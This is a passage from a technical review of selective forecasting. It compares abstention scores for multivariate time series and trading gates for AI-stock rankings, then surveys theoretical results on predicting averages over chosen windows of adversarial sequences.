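Forecasts of several related series can each look reasonable but not make sense together. If two neighbouring districts normally use electricity at the same times, a forecast that sends their demand in opposite directions is suspicious. Xie and Alsinglawi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, turn this idea into a difficulty score. Their system learns how strongly each pair of series is linked, then calculates

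E = (1/D²) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij Σ_h (ŷ_hi − ŷ_hj)²,

where D is the number of series, A_ij is the strength of the link between series i and j, and ŷ_hi is the forecast for series i at step h. The system abstains when E is high.

Suppose two series are linked with strength 1 in each direction. If the forecasts for both are 1 and then 2, E is 0. If the forecasts are 1 then 2 for one series and 2 then 1 for the other, E is 1. Doubling all four numbers in the second case raises E to 4, although the pattern is the same. The score therefore partly measures the size of the forecast movements, and some of its success may come from avoiding volatile periods.

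Xie and Alsinglawi compared their score with the Time-Energy Model, which assesses whether a forecast looks plausible as a whole. Brusokas (2025) reported in *The Time-Energy Model* that the model reduced error by up to 49.1%, and that a related system built on pretrained forecasting models reduced it by up to 35.4% at a target coverage of 50% or more. These figures are best cases, so they are weak evidence of the usual gain.

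The next table shows squared errors for a network called PatchTST on weather data. Without abstention, its error was 0.169. The second column uses a threshold chosen from the scores of all the test forecasts. This guarantees the right coverage but wouldn't be possible in live use. The last two columns use thresholds from separate validation data.

| Target coverage | New score, test threshold | New score, validation threshold | Time-Energy Model, validation threshold |
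|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
| 70% | 0.138 | 0.149 | 0.172 |
| 50% | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.179 |

The new score helped in most of the other tests too. At exactly 50% coverage, it lowered the error in 23 of the 28 combinations of dataset and forecasting network. In the worst case, with a network called TimesNet on data from electrical transformers, it raised the error by 26%.

The gain comes partly from the links between series and partly from training the score to rise with the forecasting error. When the researchers removed this training, abstaining on half of PatchTST's weather forecasts made the average error 8% worse than not abstaining. On electricity data, abstaining still reduced the error by 13%, compared with 15% for the full method, so the links seem to be much more informative there.

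### Which stocks, and which days?

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) uses separate gates to decide when to trade and how much to trust each stock's predicted rank. The system ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days, then buys the top ten and bets against the bottom ten. The date gate stops all trading when recent rankings have matched actual returns poorly, with small adjustments for unusual data and for disagreement with a second model. The stock gate uses a model to predict how far each stock's actual rank will be from its predicted rank. It cuts positions by 30%, rather than abstaining, in the 15% of stocks with the highest predicted uncertainty.

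Sanderink chose the settings using data up to the end of 2023, then tested them on 14 months from January 2024. A rally in AI shares changed which companies did well in 2024, and the average correlation between predicted and actual ranks fell from 0.072 to 0.010. The rankings were then almost useless, but the uncertainty estimates for individual stocks still separated large errors from small ones.

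The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual rank from 2024 onward, where 1 is the distance from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The last column shows what that average would be if the ranking were random and the uncertainty depended only on how far a share was from the middle.

| Predicted uncertainty | Actual rank error | Expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
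| Lowest fifth | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Second | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| Third | 0.308 | 0.313 |
| Fourth | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Highest fifth | 0.427 | 0.453 |

The two columns are close because shares ranked near the top or bottom can miss by more. If actual ranks are random, a share placed in the middle misses by 0.25 on average and one placed at the very top misses by 0.5. For a share at a distance d from the middle, the expected miss is 0.25 + d². Sanderink notes this effect and also that a share's predicted rank was the most important input to the error-prediction model. The model could therefore sort errors within a day without any information on whether the ranking worked.

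The uncertainty measure is based largely on a share's rank, which also helps explain why it did not show that the whole model had failed. Every day has shares at the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, so the average uncertainty is similar every day. In Sanderink's tests, it was 0.259 during the 2024 failure and 0.271 at other times. Combining the uncertainty of all the shares on a given day did no better than chance at predicting whether the ranking would work.

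The date gate looks better. It kept the system out of the market on 47% of days, and the ranking worked on 80% of the remaining days, compared with 66% of all days. But about half of the days it skipped were good ones. The 80% may also overstate how well the gate predicts the success of a new ranking, because Sanderink defines a day as good if the latest rankings with known results were successful, and those same results feed into the gate.

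The portfolio results show the cost of abstaining. The table gives Sharpe ratios, which divide average returns by their variability, so higher is better.

| Policy | Whole period | 2024 onward | Largest loss, March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 2.73 | 1.65 | 7.4% |
| Date gate only | 1.93 | −0.32 | 7.4% |
| Date gate, positions adjusted for volatility | 1.89 | 0.38 | 8.4% |
| The same, with the stock gate | 1.88 | 0.93 | 6.7% |

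The date gate lowered the Sharpe ratio in both periods and, on its own, did not reduce the largest loss. Sanderink cautions that gated and ungated portfolios aren't directly comparable, because a gated portfolio earns nothing while it isn't invested. But the investor still loses those earnings unless the money can earn something elsewhere, as it could in the system of several strategies that Sanderink has in mind.

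Adding the stock gate seems to have helped from 2024 onward, but 14 monthly returns are weak evidence. The paper's conclusion also gives this combined policy a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for the whole period, which conflicts with the 1.88 reported elsewhere in the paper.

The shares with the highest expected errors often had the strongest predictions, which the strategy trades on, so avoiding them all would have removed the bets that were supposed to make money. Sanderink argues that cutting only the most uncertain positions works better than scaling every position by its uncertainty. The evidence for this is unclear, because the text gives a Sharpe ratio of −0.45 from 2024 onward for one version of the scaling method, while a table gives 0.95.

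### Comparing the gains with simple rules

With a target of 70% coverage, the percentile-based system reduced NHITS's error on monthly tourism data by 21%, compared with 15% for the recent-error rule. At exactly 70% coverage, Xie and Alsinglawi's score reduced PatchTST's squared error on weather data by 18%, or only about 10% once the squaring is undone. The datasets also differ, so we can't tell from these figures which system is better at choosing what to forecast.

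The advantage over simpler methods was sometimes small. With half of PatchTST's weather forecasts kept, Xie and Alsinglawi's score gave an error of 0.134, compared with 0.140 for an ordinary error-prediction model. On one set of transformer data, their score gave 0.195, compared with 0.199 for a standard method that randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the forecast changes.

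Only Sanderink tested rules based directly on market volatility. Given one good day and one bad day picked at random, the date gate gave the good day a higher value 71% of the time. A rule that favours days with low recent market volatility did so 60% of the time, and one based on the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, did so 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. If the definition of a good day gives the date gate an advantage, this comparison is biased in its favour. Sanderink doesn't report what a portfolio that avoided volatile periods would have earned.

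The other three studies don't test skipping cases where the series has been volatile, although the recent-error rule is similar. They also don't compare the forecasts they keep with a simple baseline, such as last year's value, so their systems may be choosing cases that any method could forecast well.

### Does coverage on new data match the target?

Stradiotti and colleagues report coverage most fully. All their methods consistently achieved coverage no more than five percentage points below the target on test data, and partial and interval abstention usually came closer to the target than full abstention.

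The percentile-based study sets its thresholds on earlier data but doesn't report how many new forecasts the system rejected, which makes some of its most impressive results hard to interpret. On one set of quarterly series, KAN's error fell from 0.115 to 0.061 when the target rejection rate rose from 10% to 20%. Raising the target may have caught nearly all of the worst cases, or the system may have rejected far more than 20% of the forecasts.

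Xie and Alsinglawi don't tabulate actual coverage either, but their results show that it could be far from the target. In six of 168 tests with validation thresholds, the system accepted no forecasts at all, although the target was 50% or 70%. In another case, the error at all three targets was exactly the same as without abstention, so the system almost certainly accepted every forecast.

Their largest gain probably has the same cause. With a network called Autoformer on transformer data, error fell by 68% when a threshold set on validation data was meant to keep half of the forecasts, but by only 19% when the researchers kept exactly half. Both tests used the same network and score, so the threshold probably kept far fewer than half.

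Sanderink's date gate has no target for the share of days it accepts. Sanderink chose the threshold to make the accepted days reliable without abstaining too often. The share of days without trading ranged from 11% in the first half of 2023 to 86% in the first half of 2022.

### What happens when conditions change?

Stradiotti and colleagues found good coverage, but their test was easy because they divided the series at random. Their COVID-19 data, for example, contain daily cases in 380 local areas of the UK over the same 110 days. The system learned from some areas and then forecast the last ten days in others, so its training data included outcomes from those ten days that nobody could have known when making the forecast. The electrocardiogram test doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't include a change of conditions either. The researchers leave detecting unfamiliar cases to future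 work.

The percentile-based system faced a harder test when it was moved from one collection of series to another. It ranked errors less well on the new collection until the researchers adjusted it with some of the new data. Before that, the simple recent-error rule sometimes ranked them better. The study doesn't test a sudden change within a series, when earlier data from the same series would be less useful for adjusting the system.

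Sanderink's test on 2024 comes closest to the situation a user would worry about, because the settings were fixed before the model stopped working. The date gate did respond, but with a delay, because the outcome of each ranking is known only after 20 trading days. In March 2024, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks was already −0.11 while the gate still allowed trading, and the system didn't stop trading completely until May. If a failure lasted only a month, the gate could close after most of the losses and still be closed during the recovery.

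## Can a forecaster who chooses when to predict succeed on any sequence?

A threshold set on past cases can fail when new cases differ from them, as happened to several of the systems above. Computer scientists have asked what a forecaster can still do without assuming any link between past and future. If the forecaster can choose when to predict and how long a period the forecast covers, one method works on any sequence of bounded numbers, even one that an opponent designed to be unpredictable. But it forecasts only the average over that period, and it may need an extremely long sequence to be accurate.

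*High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Drucker, 2011) introduced the problem as the "density prediction game". A sequence of n numbers between 0 and 1 arrives one at a time. The numbers could record whether it rained each day, or daily share-price changes rescaled to fit the range. The forecaster must make exactly one forecast, of the average of the next w numbers, and chooses both w and when to make the forecast. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual average.

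The opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance and may know the forecaster's method, but not its random choices. Qiao and Valiant (2019), in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, call this setting selective prediction too, although here the forecaster chooses which period to predict instead of abstaining on cases with high estimated error.

### Predicting at a random scale

Suppose n is a power of two, 2^k. Drucker's method has four steps.

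1. Pick a whole number r from 1 to k at random.
2. Divide the sequence into blocks of 2^r numbers and pick one block at random.
3. Wait for that block and observe its first half.
4. Predict that its second half will have the same average.

With 1,024 days of data, k is 10. If r comes out as 6, the forecaster picks one of 16 blocks of 64 days, observes its first 32 days and forecasts the next 32.

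The table applies the method to the sequence 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1, which has three scales.

| Length of each half | Averages compared | Squared differences | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 1, 1 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 and 1, 0.5 and 1 | 1, 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The three scales are equally likely, so the expected squared error is the average of the last column, 0.3125. Qiao and Valiant prove that for n numbers this expected error never exceeds 1/log₂ n, which is 1/3 when n is 8.

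### Why no sequence is hard at every scale

The proof splits the sequence's variance across scales. If the two halves of a block have averages a and b, the average of the whole block is halfway between them, |a − b|/2 from each. The variance of the numbers in the block is therefore the average variance within the two halves plus (a − b)²/4.

The same split applies to each half, then to each quarter, and so on down to single numbers, which have no variance. Let D_r be the mean squared difference between neighbouring halves at scale r. Adding up the pieces gives the variance of the whole sequence:

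V = ¼ (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_k).

The method picks each scale with probability 1/k, so its expected squared error is

(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_k) / k = 4V/k.

Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so the expected squared error is at most 1/k, or 1/log₂ n. In the example, five of the eight numbers are 1, so V is 5/8 × 3/8 = 0.234, and 4V/3 is 0.3125, as in the table.

Drucker used essentially this argument but with a looser limit on the variance, which gave 4/k. Qiao and Valiant obtained 1/k differently, by induction on the length of the sequence.

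If every number is 0 or 1, the variance depends only on how many 1s there are, so rearranging the numbers can't change the expected error. The mean squared differences for the sequence 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5625, which average 0.3125, the same as for the quite different sequence in the table. An opponent can make one scale harder only by making others easier, and doesn't know which scale the forecaster will pick.

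### How long must the sequence be?

The guarantee improves very slowly, because doubling the length of the sequence adds only one scale. A sequence of 16,384 days, about 45 years, has 14 scales. The bound on the expected squared error is then 1/14, or 0.071, equivalent to missing the average by 27 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points would take 100 scales, or about 10³⁰ days.

A forecaster who always predicts an average of 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. The error bound for Drucker's method is below 0.25 only when the sequence has more than 16 numbers.

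A forecaster can reduce the error somewhat by choosing how much weight to give each past number, instead of simply averaging the most recent ones. *Worst-Case Analysis for Randomly Collected Data* (Chen, Valiant and Valiant, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes these weights. In the paper's experiment, the algorithm made the worst-case error two to three times smaller, but the error still shrank only in proportion to 1/log n.

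Qiao and Valiant show that no method can shrink the error at a faster rate on every sequence, because for any method, some sequence gives an expected squared error of at least 1/(64 log₂ n). To prove this, they build a random sequence that is about equally uncertain at every scale. They start with an expected average of 0.5 for the whole sequence, then randomly shift the expected average of each half up or down, then of each quarter, and so on until every number is 0 or 1. Fair coin flips would not be hard enough to predict, because their average over a long period is reliably close to 0.5.

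Each round of shifts adds a variance of 1/(4k). Any period the forecaster chooses contains a block at least a quarter as long as the period, whose shift the forecaster has not yet seen. That block alone adds an uncertainty of at least (¼)² × 1/(4k), or 1/(64k). This holds even if the forecaster studies the data before choosing a period. Drucker's method chooses the period before seeing any data, so studying the data could reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. That factor could be large. With 45 years of daily data, the lower bound is 0.001 and the upper bound from Drucker's method is 0.071, so a much better method could exist.

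### Fixed dates and deadlines

Most real forecasters don't have this much freedom. An economist who has to forecast next year's growth every December can't choose when to forecast or how long a period to cover. Qiao and Valiant show that the guarantee no longer holds if the forecaster loses either choice or has to forecast the whole remaining sequence.

- If the opponent knows the moment of the forecast, they can toss a coin and make every later number 0 or every later number 1. No forecast can then have an expected squared error below 1/4.
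- If they know the length, they can build the sequence from blocks about half as long, each all 0s or all 1s at random. Every possible period contains at least one complete block that the forecaster hasn't seen, so the expected error is at least 1/16.
- If the forecaster can choose the moment but must forecast the average of all the remaining numbers, the opponent can use blocks covering half the sequence, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. One unseen block always makes up at least a quarter of what remains, and the expected error is at least 1/64.

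In all three cases, therefore, for any sequence length, some sequence gives an error of at least 1/64. When the forecaster can freely choose both the moment and the length, the error tends to zero. But the bound of 1/log₂ n falls below 1/64 only when the sequence has more than 2⁶⁴ numbers, so the third result doesn't show that a deadline increases the error in a record of realistic length. The evidence that choosing the moment reduces the error is much stronger, because 1/log₂ n is below 1/4 once there are more than 16 numbers.

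The guarantee also requires that the sequence doesn't react to the forecaster. It would not cover a central bank whose inflation forecast changes the prices companies set, or a trader whose rivals can see which period the trader has chosen and respond.

### Starting only at certain times

Some forecasters can choose when to predict, but only from certain times. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, give the example of an investor who may not trade some commodities in particular seasons. They assume that the forecaster sees every number but can start a forecast only at times on a fixed list.

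How much this hurts depends on the gaps between the allowed times. Let l₁, l₂, …, l_m be the lengths of these gaps, with the last one running to the end of the sequence. Liu and Qiao define a measure called approximate uniformity:

U = the largest value of (l_i + … + l_j) / max(l_i, …, l_j) over all runs of consecutive gaps.

If the gaps are 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 30, the first five add up to 12 and the longest of them is 3, which gives 12/3, or 4. Including the last gap lowers this to 42/30, or 1.4, so U is 4. When the forecaster can start at any time, every gap is 1 and U is n. When forecasts are allowed once a week for 128 weeks, U is 128.

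Liu and Qiao prove that the forecaster can keep the expected squared error below a constant times 1/log U. Their method joins neighbouring gaps into longer blocks, none more than twice as long as another. It then picks a scale at random, much as Drucker's method does. This works because U measures roughly how many such blocks the forecaster can make.

Having many allowed times does not guarantee that the error approaches zero. If the gaps between them double (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), U never exceeds 2, and the error on some sequence is at least 1/64 however many times are allowed. The allowed times can also be chosen by removing those inside the middle third of the sequence, then those inside the middle third of each remaining part, and so on. A sequence of 59,049 numbers then has 2,047 allowed starting times, but U is only 3 and the error on some sequence is at least 1/144. Evenly spaced times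 are the best arrangement, up to a constant factor.

Epidemic forecasting, which Liu and Qiao also mention, could be an example. Suppose forecasts are useful every day for the 100 days of a pandemic, and then not for ten years. One pandemic gives a U of about 100. Later pandemics would not raise U until about 100 pandemics had passed, because the long gaps between them dominate the calculation.

The measure is not exact. In some arrangements, the forecaster can achieve an error of about 1/U, far below 1/log U, by skipping short stretches, which reduces accuracy only slightly. For most lists drawn at random, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. This happens, for instance, if every moment has the same chance of being allowed and the expected number of allowed times is large enough.

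### Single events

These guarantees apply only to averages. To forecast a single event reliably, a forecaster has to assume something about the sequence. If the events are fair coin flips, nobody can predict one of them with more than a 50% chance of being right, even if they can choose which flip to predict.

Drucker illustrates the problem with a frog that can watch traffic for as long as it likes but must eventually pick a minute with no car to cross the road. In constant traffic, it can't succeed. If at most one car will ever come, the frog can pick one of the first 100 minutes at random, and its chance of being hit is at most 1%. A fixed rule would be worse, because an opponent who knew the chosen minute could send the car then.

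Drucker's main result uses a much weaker assumption, that the share of minutes with a car, counted from the start, keeps returning to about 10% or lower. The frog then has a strategy that succeeds with a probability as close to 90% as desired. Roughly, it becomes more willing to cross when it has seen fewer cars. If cars came independently in 10% of minutes, no strategy could do better than 90%, so this one matches the historical frequency without improving on it, but it doesn't require the cars to be independent.

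### Forecasting a forecaster's errors

Brier scores are also numbers between 0 and 1, so Drucker's method can predict a forecaster's average score over a coming set of questions. The method also applies to the difference between the forecaster's score and a baseline's, since the formula 4V/k holds for any numbers.

The analyst in the earlier example, who says 60% when the baseline correctly says 50%, scores 0.01 worse on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 1,024 such questions, the expected squared error of Drucker's method is 4 × 0.01/10, or 0.004. This is equivalent to missing the average difference by 0.063, about six times the difference itself. If the questions were known to be independent, the forecaster could use the first 512 to predict the average for the other 512 with a typical error of about 0.006, a tenth of the error of Drucker's method, which assumes nothing about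 the questions.

A manager might prefer to choose which of several forecasting models to use for the coming period. Qiao and Valiant give an example in which the obvious rule, picking the model with the best recent record, keeps failing. Each model alternates between good and bad spells, whose length differs from model to model, so the one that has just done best is always about to do badly.

A later paper, *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning* (Qiao and Valiant, 2021), shows that it is safer to pick a model at random, giving models with better recent records a higher chance. This prevents tiny differences between records from deciding the choice. In a version that also uses older data, the excess loss over the best model for the predicted period tends to zero as the sequence grows, and the number of models has very little effect on it.

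None of these methods identifies which events are hard. A prediction of the average Brier score over the next 32 questions assigns all 32 the same difficulty. Drucker's method picks a period before the first number arrives, so it doesn't find an easier one either. In the worked sequence, the middle scale had ten times the error of the largest, but a forecaster using the method would be equally likely to pick either.
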